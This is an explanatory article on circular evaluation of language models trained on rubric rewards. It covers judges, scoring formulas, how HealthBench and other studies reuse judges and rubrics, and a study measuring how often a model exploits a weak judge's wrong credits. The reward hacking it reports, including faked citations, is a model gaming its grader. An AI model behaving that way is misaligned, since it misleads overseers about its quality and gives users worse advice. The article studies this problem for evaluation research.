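# Circular evaluation of models trained on rubric rewards

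## How rubric training and rubric scoring can share the same parts

Developers improve language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical score (the reward), and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well when a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has one correct result or code that must pass a set of tests. Programs cannot check medical advice, legal analysis and much scientific explanation this way, so since 2025 many researchers have used rubrics instead. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one prompt (the question or conversation that the model must answer). A second language model reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets.

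Rubrics were used to test models before they were used to train them, and they are now used for both. A research group may train a model on rubric rewards and then report its score on a rubric benchmark. The evaluation is circular if the benchmark shares its judge, rubric author, rubric style or scoring rule with the training reward. The score can then rise because the model has learned what the scoring procedure credits, even if its answers have not become more useful. The model may still have improved, but a reader cannot distinguish improvement from familiarity with the scoring.

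### Rubrics, judges and the reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training set of about 20,000 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, which the language model GPT-4o wrote with access to a reference answer. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. An answer earns five points for applying the right formula, five for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the four hours, and four for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. Showing the arithmetic, using the patient's data and interpreting his base deficit earn two or three points each. The last criterion has a weight of −1 and applies when the answer omits the danger of overcorrection.

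Each line of a rubric is a criterion, which a language model called the judge (some sources say grader or verifier) marks as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, send their judges the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric in one message and ask for a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict on every line. They tell the judge to refuse credit when an answer meets only some parts of a criterion, unless those parts are just examples (introduced by "such as"). When a criterion describes something bad, the judge still reports whether the description fits the answer, and the criterion's negative weight turns a match into a penalty.

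The rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on what goes wrong when this sum becomes a training target, gives the usual formula:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The numerator is the sum of the answer's points, including penalties, and the denominator is the most points an answer could earn. Clipping turns a negative result into 0.

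Take an invented prompt, "I have been vomiting since last night. What should I do?", with four criteria and four possible answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get urgent care if there is blood in the vomit or no fluid stays down for a day | +8 | met | met | not met | not met |
| Recommends small, frequent sips of fluid | +5 | met | not met | met | met |
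| Asks about age, pregnancy or other illness | +3 | not met | not met | met | met |
| Recommends antibiotics without an examination | −6 | not met | not met | not met | met |
| Points | | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Reward (points divided by 16) | | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The three positive lines are presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something. The antibiotics line is an absence criterion, which rewards avoiding something or being correct. Answers B and C earn the same reward, although only B gives the one warning that could save a life. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this kind of scoring compensatory because points add up with no minimum coverage, so an answer can make up for a missed criterion with others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that each criterion is worth a fixed number of points however hard it is to satisfy. A model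 that cannot reliably judge when vomiting is an emergency can still learn to mention fluids every time.

Research groups vary the formula. Mahmoud and colleagues add the absolute weight of every penalty an answer avoids to its points, then divide by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Answer A then scores 19/22, or 0.86, and a blank page scores 6/22, or 0.27, because it doesn't recommend antibiotics. All the weights in their training data were positive, so the two formulas gave the same result there. Gunjal and colleagues rephrased their penalties as positive criteria, such as "avoids misinformation", and gave them positive weights. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and return one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of using a sum.

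### The training loop

Training starts from an existing model, here the starting model, and repeats a short cycle.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues both drew 16. Some randomness in the sampling makes the answers differ.
2. A judge marks every answer against the prompt's rubric, and the formula turns the marks into rewards. The judge in this role is the training judge.
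3. An algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. The usual choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer only with the others in its group.

In the vomiting example, the average reward is 0.48. Answer A scores 0.33 above the average and D scores 0.36 below it, so the update pushes the model strongly towards A and away from D. It also pushes the model slightly towards B and C, by equal amounts. The model then moves on to other prompts and later writes new answers with its updated parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues produced their trained model by going through 12,519 medical prompts five times.

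In their set-up, the model sees only the prompt, not the rubric, and learns about the criteria only through the rewards. Training reinforces whatever features separate the higher-scoring answers in a group from the lower-scoring ones. If the judge tends to give credit for a confident list of warning signs, the model will write more of these lists, whether or not the criterion's author had them in mind. A criterion that all 16 answers in a group meet, or that none meets, doesn't affect the comparison.

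### HealthBench

Medical studies of rubric training commonly report results on HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025 with 5,000 realistic health conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of a UK government version of the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the scenarios span 26 specialties and 49 languages.

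Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used the benchmark to grade the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, quotes two criteria. An answer gains seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. In the questions the paper used, the median rubric had 12 criteria, and about 30% of criteria described content to avoid. Across the whole benchmark, Inspect Evals counts 39% of criteria under completeness and 33% under accuracy. The rest cover context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

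The HealthBench score for one conversation is the points earned divided by the maximum possible points, and the benchmark score is the average over conversations. This is the same as the reward formula, except that Inspect Evals clips only the final average. An answer to the vomiting question that only recommended antibiotics would therefore count as −0.38 in the average, while its clipped reward would be 0.

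HealthBench has two kinds of criteria, and a model can do well on one and poorly on the other. Example-specific criteria, like the warfarin line, each apply to a single conversation. The 34 consensus criteria are general and apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. OpenAI labels this set "Validated by 2+ Physicians", and it covers 3,671 of the 5,000 prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses the example-specific criteria to measure how much of a rubric an answer covers and the consensus criteria to measure whether the answer suits the person who asked.

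OpenAI scores HealthBench with its own GPT-4.1 as the judge, but other implementations can use a different one. Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini by default. With that judge on the full set, it gave the older GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, compared with 0.16 in the original paper, and gave GPT-4o 0.32, the same as in the paper.

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's grading against a separate collection of physician judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the collection contains 60,896 judgments by 186 of the 262 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and none had more than five. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. F1 combines the share of a grader's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria it finds, and macro-F1 averages that figure with the corresponding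 one for "not met". Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked everything met would be right 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check in 2026 on a random 3,000 of the physician-graded examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at 0.707, and the physicians agreed with one another at 0.681. GPT-4.1 is therefore about as good a stand-in for a physician as another physician is, but this is a fairly low bar because the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and physicians split most often over middling answers.

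The check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so the agreement figures do not directly measure how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of example-specific ones. It also uses a fixed set of answers, none of which come from a model trained against the judge. A judge can agree well with physicians on those answers and still have tendencies that a model would learn to exploit over thousands of rounds of reward.

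### Five things that training and test can share

The most familiar kind of overlap is in the prompts. If test questions also appear in training, a model can do well by remembering them, so researchers test on held-out prompts, which training never uses. Four other kinds of overlap can remain even when the prompts are held out.

The same person, team or language model can write both the training and test rubrics, and the author's habits then affect both. For example, one physician always includes a criterion about the patient's age, and GPT-4o may always include one for a reminder to consult a professional. A held-out author is a person or model that wrote test criteria and had no part in the training rubrics. Rubrics by different authors can still share a style, for example when both consist mostly of presence criteria and break an answer into many small points. Training and test can also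 use the same judge model, or two judges from one family (models from one developer or line), which may share biases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a judge from the training judge's own family understated a fall in quality that an outside judge recorded. The scoring rule can also be shared. If the test uses the same weighted sum as the reward, an answer that drops the critical warning to pick up two easy points gains as much on the test as it did in training.

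Suppose a model trains on 10,000 medical prompts and learns to end every answer with a list of warning signs and a question about the user's age, because the training rubrics reward both. It is then tested on 1,000 held-out prompts with rubrics by the same author. The model cannot have memorised anything about these prompts. Both habits still earn points, because the author still asks for them and the judge still credits them. The rise in the score is a real generalisation to new prompts, but the held-out prompts cannot show whether the model has learned medicine or has learned what this author and this judge reward.

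Training and scoring can share a source even when their criteria are worded differently, as in *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers grouped the physicians' HealthBench criteria into 29 general ones, trained models with those as the reward, and tested them on held-out HealthBench conversations. They write that scoring with the physicians' original rubrics instead of the 29 criteria avoids circular evaluation. This does keep the exact training criteria out of the test. But the 29 criteria come from HealthBench rubrics, and they acknowledge that the held-out conversations match the training ones in task categories, data source and the way physicians wrote the rubrics, so only the conversations are new. Their further test on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with its own categories of criteria, is more independent because it also changes the source and the rubrics.

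### Judge error and rubric omission

A shared judge and shared rubrics hide different faults. Suppose the trained model answers the vomiting question with "see a doctor if your symptoms do not improve". The eight-point criterion requires a specific warning about blood or a day without fluids, so marking it as met is a judge error. A more careful judge with the same rubric would not award the points.

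Now suppose the model's response gives the full warning, recommends sips of fluid, asks about pregnancy and proposes no antibiotics. The response scores 1.0. But it is also 2,000 words long, puts the warning near the end and invents an interaction between ginger tea and a common blood-pressure drug. The rubric has no criteria for length, order or invented facts. This is rubric omission, where a response meets the criteria but the criteria leave out something that matters. A better judge would give the same score, because this one applied the rubric correctly.

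Mahmoud and colleagues tested for judge error and rubric omission separately. To isolate judge error, they kept the prompts, answers, rubrics and formula fixed and replaced the training judge with a reference panel of several stronger judges from different developers, used only for evaluation. To detect rubric omission, they compared the verdicts of strong judges that had the rubric with those of a rubric-free judge that compared whole answers. They found both faults, and using a stronger training judge did not fix rubric omission.

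Some losses fit neither description neatly. Answer C in the table omits the urgent warning. The rubric includes that warning and the judge made no error, but the weighted sum let other points make up for the omission. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage in medicine to this summing, while Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the rubrics leave important failures unspecified. The disagreement affects the remedy, because adding criteria would do little to fix a fault in the sum.

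A hypothetical example shows how to read a comparison between judges. After a model trains on rubric rewards, two judges score the model from before and after training on the same held-out prompts with the same rubrics.

| | Starting model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Independent judge | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Difference between judges | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

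Before training, the independent judge scored the answers 0.05 lower than the training judge did. After training, the gap was 0.18. Both judges saw the same answers and criteria, so the 0.13 increase comes from the judges and not from the questions, the rubrics or the formula. About two-thirds of the gain in the training judge's scores does not appear in the independent judge's scores.

Part of the 0.13 difference in gains could arise because the independent judge is stricter. It gave the starting model 0.35 where the training judge gave 0.40, which is 88% as much. If it had scored the improvement at the same ratio, its gain would have been about 0.175, only 0.025 less than the training judge's. The other 0.105 needs another explanation, and the most likely is that training moved the model towards answers that the training judge overrates. But the independent judge may be wrong, for instance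 if it rejects correct advice in unfamiliar wording that the trained model has come to prefer. Human graders would have to mark a sample of the disputed criteria to settle that. The 0.13 is a share of rubric points, so it doesn't mean that 13% of the answers are bad. It could come from a few large disputes or from a small one on almost every prompt.

The remaining 0.07 does not measure real improvement either. Two judges can make the same mistake, particularly if they come from the same model family, and these two also used the same list of criteria. If the trained model's answers to the vomiting question now mention pregnancy more often but also contain more invented drug interactions, both judges will record a gain, even though a patient would have been better off with the starting model.

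## What published studies reuse between training and testing

Published studies of rubric training rarely change every part of the scoring between training and testing. One reason is that good rubrics are scarce, because they take expert time to write. Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, explain that they relied mainly on HealthBench because few public benchmarks offer detailed rubrics written by people. HealthBench then has to serve as both the training data and the test.

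The same thing happens outside medicine. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a small model to follow complicated instructions and took both the training and test criteria from one benchmark, AdvancedIF. Deep research agents, which search for documents and write long reports with citations, are a partial exception. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write most of the training rubrics and tested on benchmarks whose criteria people had written or verified.

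The table covers eight training runs from six studies, with the greatest overlap between training and testing at the top. Gunjal and colleagues appear three times because their runs differ in what they reuse.

| Study | Source of training rubrics | Training judge | Test benchmark | Author of test criteria | Test judge | Check outside the rubric method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | HealthBench physicians | Qwen3-32B | 1,000 other HealthBench prompts | The same physicians | Qwen3-32B | None |
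| Gunjal and colleagues, HealthBench run | HealthBench physicians, or a language model | GPT-4o-mini | 1,000 other HealthBench prompts | The same physicians | Not stated for this run | None |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | AdvancedIF experts | Gemini-3-Flash | 81 other AdvancedIF prompts | The same experts | Gemini-3-Flash, then GPT-5.4-mini | IFEval, where a program checks the instructions |
| Yang and colleagues | 29 criteria derived from HealthBench | Not stated | Other HealthBench prompts; CSEDB | HealthBench physicians; CSEDB's human authors | GPT-4.1 | None |
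| Gunjal and colleagues, medical run | GPT-4o, from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | HealthBench | Physicians | GPT-4o-mini | None |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, from search results; some reused from Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | HealthBench and three research benchmarks | People wrote or verified them | Each benchmark's official protocol | Short-answer questions |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, checked by GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Three research benchmarks | People wrote or verified them | Each benchmark's official protocol | A separate evaluation of the rubrics |
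| Gunjal and colleagues, science run | o3-mini, from reference answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPQA-Diamond | None (multiple choice) | Answer matching | The test itself |

For the main results in the top three rows, little changes between training and testing except the prompts. Yang and colleagues reworded the criteria but kept their source, and it is unclear whether they also kept the judge. Gunjal and colleagues tested their medical run on criteria from a different author but used the same judge. The two deep research studies changed who wrote the criteria, and may have changed the judge, but kept the checklist format. Only the multiple-choice test, the program-checked instructions and the short-answer questions also drop that format. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge the most, using a reference panel and a rubric-free judge.

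All six studies trained Alibaba's Qwen models, and Lan and colleagues also tried a Llama and a Mistral model. A Qwen judge therefore often marked the answers of a smaller Qwen model. Rao and Callison-Burch list self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text like its own, among the known biases of language model judges.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released their paper in July 2025 and presented a version with the same headline results at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Their best rubric-trained models beat a direct-rating baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 26 to 34 points out of 100 would be a gain of about 31%.

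Each figure compares two models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged both throughout training. For the baseline, it received only the prompt and the answer and gave a mark from 1 to 10. For the best rubric model, it also received the prompt's rubric but still gave one overall mark. Training on the weighted sum of criteria instead did slightly worse overall. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

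The baseline partly controls for the shared judge. If training on GPT-4o-mini's marks teaches a model to write what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, both models could have learned this, so the difference between them must come from something else. The rubrics are the obvious candidate, but the HealthBench comparison can't show whether they taught the model more medicine or taught it to cover many small points, which would raise its score on a test that grades small points.

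In an appendix, the researchers report repeating the training with three Qwen judges in place of GPT-4o-mini. Rubrics beat direct rating with every judge, but the advantage varied widely. It was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with the 14-billion one and 4.7 with the 7-billion one. The paper gives no uncertainty for these figures, so the two smallest differences may be noise.

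GPQA-Diamond avoids most of the circularity because a program extracts the chosen option and compares it with the answer key. The researchers used GPT-4o only when the extraction failed. They ran each model ten times, with the answer options in a different order each time. Their error bars show the variation between runs, which is smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of questions.

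The 7% gain is only limited support for the 31% gain. The researchers tested their medical models on HealthBench and their science models on GPQA-Diamond, so the exact-answer test did not check the medical models, which produced the larger gain. They also chose the science training prompts to match GPQA-Diamond's subject categories, and many of the science criteria check for the correct answer. One rubric, for a question about dissolving boric acid, gives five points for stating that it dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. This is similar to ordinary training on checkable answers, so the gain may owe little to the other criteria.

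The researchers also tested whether rubrics make judges more accurate. They took 3,027 expert answers from HealthBench that clinicians had approved, had the model o3 write a worse version of each, and asked judges of several sizes to score both. Every judge picked the better answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the small judges improved most. This supports using rubrics to judge such answers, but none of the answers came from a model trained for hundreds of steps on the judge's rewards.

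### Training and testing on HealthBench

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts and trained on about 3,500 of the rest. This let them compare the rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by language models.

| Training signal | Score on the 1,000 held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
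| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubric run scored 12 points above the run that used a plain overall mark. Most of that gain does not require rubrics, since showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points. The researchers write that even their weakest rubric run significantly surpassed the reference-answer baseline, but it scored only 0.3 points higher.

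The same physicians wrote the test criteria and one set of training rubrics. The run trained on their rubrics scored 1.1 points below the run trained on the best model-written rubrics, though it should have scored highest if sharing an author raised scores a great deal. The 1.1-point difference is too small to interpret, because two runs that appear to use the same recipe, with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, scored 35.9% and 37.2% in different parts of the paper.

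This is only mild evidence against a large effect of authorship, because the best model-written rubrics were not independent of the physicians either. The language model wrote them from HealthBench's own reference answers, so they could reflect the benchmark's criteria for a good answer. Without the reference answers, the score fell by almost four points. The rubrics may have lost expert knowledge or information about what HealthBench rewards, and the experiment had no second benchmark to distinguish between these explanations.

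### Alternating Reinforcement Learning

A March 2026 study by Lan and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had a larger overlap between training and testing. They split HealthBench at random into 4,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, and graded responses to both with the physicians' criteria, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. They also organised training around HealthBench's five categories of criteria, such as completeness and accuracy.

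After a random split, the training and test sets share rubric criteria as well as authors. About 73% of HealthBench's prompts include consensus criteria, which are repeated word for word from prompt to prompt, so about 730 of the 1,000 test prompts should have at least one criterion that also appeared in training. For example, the researchers print a prompt asking whether a herbal supplement could interact with blood pressure medication, and its whole rubric is two general criteria that would fit hundreds of other questions.

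The method itself addresses a weakness of the weighted sum. An accurate but incomplete answer and a complete but inaccurate one can both get a middling reward, which gives GRPO little to learn from. The researchers express the usual reward $R$ as a weighted average of the category rewards $R_m$, with weights $\beta_m$ that add up to 1:

$$R = \sum_m \beta_m R_m, \qquad \text{Var}(R) < \sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\right)$$

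$\sigma^2$ is the variance of each category's reward, which they assume is equal across categories, and $\rho$ is an upper limit on the correlation between any two categories. With five equally weighted categories and correlations below 0.3, the sum has less than 44% of the variance of a single category. On sampled answers, they measured a variance of 0.10 for the sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for the categories. They therefore train on one category at a time and switch categories at each pass through the data.

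At all four model sizes, alternation scored 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100 higher than the weighted sum. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 58 before training, 75.0 after training with the sum and 76.1 after training with alternation, so either kind of rubric training produced most of the gain.

The same paper contains evidence that these scores depend on the judge. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with Qwen3 judges of four sizes, then scored the results with both the training judge and Qwen3-32B.

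| Training judge | Sum, scored by training judge | Sum, scored by Qwen3-32B | Alternating, scored by training judge | Alternating, scored by Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The smallest judge rated the model trained on its rewards 0.22 higher than Qwen3-32B did. The gap shrinks as the training judge grows, and it is zero in the last row because both judges are Qwen3-32B. All the main results come from that row. A stronger judge from another developer might have revealed a gap there too, but the researchers did not use one.

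The choice of judge also changes which method wins. In the first three rows, the training judge scores the sum higher by 0.01 to 0.03, while Qwen3-32B scores alternation higher by 0.01 to 0.03. A charitable explanation is that alternation may make a model less likely to exploit a weak judge, which would be an advantage. But the disagreement also means that the ranking in the last row, where the same model judges in both training and testing, could change under an outside judge.

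A further experiment may have reused the test prompts to choose the order of training categories. The researchers improved their results from 0.712 to 0.746 by searching for the best order. At each of 15 stages, they trained a separate trial model on each category, evaluated the trials and kept the category that did best. The paper describes only the split into 4,000 training and 1,000 test prompts, with no third set for these choices. If the evaluations used the test prompts, part of the improvement comes from choosing whatever happened to score well on them.

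These scores are not comparable with HealthBench results elsewhere. Qwen3-8B scored 58 points before training in this study, but Shao and colleagues measured 16.5 for the same model with simple document retrieval and 5.9 with their own search tools. They measured 59.5 for GPT-5 with search on a sample of 100 prompts. The tools, prompts and judges all differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to the judge alone, but an 8-billion-parameter model's score of 76 does not mean it has overtaken GPT-5.

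### Deep research agents

Shao and colleagues changed more of the scoring than the HealthBench studies did. Their training rubrics also change as the model learns. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria from search results. During training, it reads several of the model's answers and adds criteria that separate good ones from bad ones, along with penalties for tricks it detects, such as copying retrieved text to make citations look accurate. The system drops criteria on which every answer scores the same.

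After reinforcement learning, DR Tulu scored 16.0 points higher on SQAv2, a benchmark of scientific literature questions, 14.7 higher on HealthBench, 7.2 higher on ResearchQA and 6.4 higher on DeepResearchBench. The largest gain was on the benchmark closest to the training data. The researchers took some of their training questions from OpenScholar, an earlier project by a team that included two of DR Tulu's joint first authors, and they cite the same project as a source of SQAv2.

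A smaller experiment in the paper used only OpenScholar questions for training. With criteria from search results, SQAv2 rose from 73.4 to 82.8 in 500 steps, while HealthBench went from 37.5 to 37.9, ResearchQA fell from 68.6 to 66.9, and DeepResearchBench barely changed. The model may just have specialised in scientific questions, so these results don't prove that it learned a scoring style. But a reader who saw only the SQAv2 scores would have greatly overestimated how broadly the model had improved.

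The short-answer tests give better support for a general improvement. Reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, yet after 1,000 steps the model gained 7.1 points on WebWalkerQA, 2.4 on 2Wiki and only 0.4 on SimpleQA. GPT-4.1 marked these answers, but it only checked whether each one matched a known fact. The model had trained on short questions in an earlier stage, but so had the comparison model.

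The researchers also tried Qwen3-8B as both rubric author and training judge, in place of the two GPT models. On SQAv2, the gain after 1,000 steps was 13.0 points with Qwen3-8B and 13.5 with the GPT models. On HealthBench, it was 1.6 points with Qwen3-8B and 4.1 with the GPT models. GPT-based training may have had an advantage on HealthBench because GPT-4.1 is the official judge for that test, or GPT-4.1 may write better medical criteria.

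Research groups also reuse one another's materials. About 4,000 of DR Tulu's training prompts came with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues followed DR Tulu in adding rewards for format, citations and search to the rubric reward, and tested on three of DR Tulu's four benchmarks. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had built their rubrics and rewards separately.

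### What frontier developers disclose

The studies above describe their training in detail because they are research papers about small, openly available models. The companies that sell the most capable models disclose less, though OpenAI has been fairly open about who wrote HealthBench and how it is judged. Yang and colleagues report that the physicians' work took 11 months.

These papers describe HealthBench as a test, but they do not report whether OpenAI trains its own models with medical rubrics, which model judges them in any such training, or whether the benchmark's physicians also wrote or reviewed training material. A reader would need these facts to place the scores of OpenAI's models in the table, because OpenAI commissioned the test, supplies its judge and reports those scores itself. The missing information does not mean that OpenAI trains this way.

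Lan and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI paper on training with rule-based rewards for safety, in which a language model checks answers against short written rules. Andrea Vallone and Alex Beutel co-wrote both that paper and the HealthBench paper. OpenAI therefore has experience with both rule-based training and rubric evaluation, but the safety rules are not medical rubrics, and the overlap in authors does not show that the two projects shared data.

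Anthropic published a similar idea in 2022 as Constitutional AI, which Lan and colleagues describe as using explicit principles written by people to produce feedback from a model. The principles are general, not specific to each prompt. Their survey of rubric training cites no developer's account of how prompt-specific rubrics are used to train a commercial flagship model. One team can also produce both a benchmark and a training method, as in the 2025 AdvancedIF paper, judging by its title.

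### When a shared format is acceptable

Using the same format for training and testing can be valid. Machine learning researchers routinely draw training and test examples from the same source, and the score on the held-out examples measures how well a model has learned that task. If a hospital wants answers that meet its own physicians' checklist, the right test is to apply that checklist to answers to new patients' questions. The case for using the same format is strongest for instruction following, because a user who asks for three bullet points in under fifty words has already given the criteria.

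The defence depends on the judge applying the criteria correctly to the trained model's answers as well as to the ordinary answers that researchers use to validate judges. The smaller Qwen judges in the study by Lan and colleagues probably did not do this, since a stronger judge gave much lower scores using the same criteria. The criteria must also cover what matters to the model's users, or at least anything the criteria omit must not get worse during training.

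The claim also has to match the test. A random split with one judge can support the claim that a method raises the share of HealthBench criteria that Qwen3-32B marks as met, but the claim that the model gives better medical advice needs evidence from outside the rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch make a similar point about their own rubric-grading software, writing that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", meaning that applying a measure the same way every time does not prove that it measures the right thing.

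Comparisons between two training methods are easier to defend, because a lenient judge may favour both equally. Gunjal and colleagues' rubric model and its direct-rating baseline shared a judge, as did the two methods that Lan and colleagues compared. But in Lan and colleagues' study, the ranking of the two methods changed with the judge in three of the four rows, so researchers have to check that the judge favours both equally. They could do this at little expense by rescoring both models' saved answers with a judge from another developer.

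## Grading the same answers with a different judge

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI had both training and independent judges score the same answers, so their results show when the scores start to differ as well as by how much.

### Training under a weak judge and a strong judge

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B four times, twice on medical prompts and twice on science prompts. The two runs in each field differed only in the judge that supplied the rewards. One used GPT-4o-mini and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model also from OpenAI. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated by language models. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the reference panel and received the same grading instructions as the training judges.

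To select the training judges, the researchers tested several candidates on the starting model's answers to 1,000 prompts per field and compared each verdict with the panel's majority vote. They chose one judge from each end of the quality range. The table also includes a Qwen judge that they did not use.

| Candidate judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Credits wrongly | Refuses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
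| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

All percentages are shares of all criteria. The weaker judges err mostly by giving credit wrongly. Training can exploit these errors because they raise the reward, while wrongly refusing credit lowers it. The Qwen judge wrongly gave credit on more than a third of all medical criteria. Lan and colleagues used a different Qwen3 model of about the same size as the judge in both training and testing, so its error rate would be useful to know. Researchers keep using weak judges partly because they are cheap.

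With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward rose steeply in both medicine and science. The panel's reward for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Its reward for the science answers rose from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250, then levelled off. By the panel's standard, the models improved only in the first half of training, but the training judge's scores did not show that the improvement had stopped. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the training reward and the panel's reward stayed close together throughout.

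### The exploitation rate

A gap between two average rewards does not show what the model is currently learning. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked only at new credits. They compared the answers at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with those from the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marked it as not met before and marks it as met now. The new credit is incorrect if all three panel members mark the criterion as not met in the same answer. The exploitation rate is the incorrect share of the new credits, by weight:

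$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, N_c\, J_c}{\sum_c w_c\, N_c}$$

The sums run over every criterion $c$ of every test prompt, and $w_c$ is the criterion's weight. $N_c$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at the checkpoint, and $J_c$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Each is 0 otherwise.

Suppose the vomiting question from earlier has a rubric with five positive criteria, and the model answers it at steps 100 and 125.

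| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members rejecting it, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the urgent-care warning about blood or a day without fluids | 8 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Recommends small, frequent sips of fluid | 5 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Explains why antibiotics rarely help | 4 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Asks about age, pregnancy or other illness | 3 | not met | met | 2 of 3 |
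| Suggests an oral rehydration solution | 2 | met | not met | 3 of 3 |

Three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 15. Only the credit for the urgent-care warning counts as incorrect, because one panel member accepted the question about age and pregnancy. The exploitation rate is therefore 8/15, or 53%. Under a majority rule it would have been 11/15, or 73%, so requiring all three judges to reject a criterion gives a lower estimate. The criterion about sips of fluid doesn't affect the rate because the model already had credit for it.

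With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% at the first measurement to 65% by the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. So by the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the model's newly earned credit was for things that three stronger judges agreed were missing.

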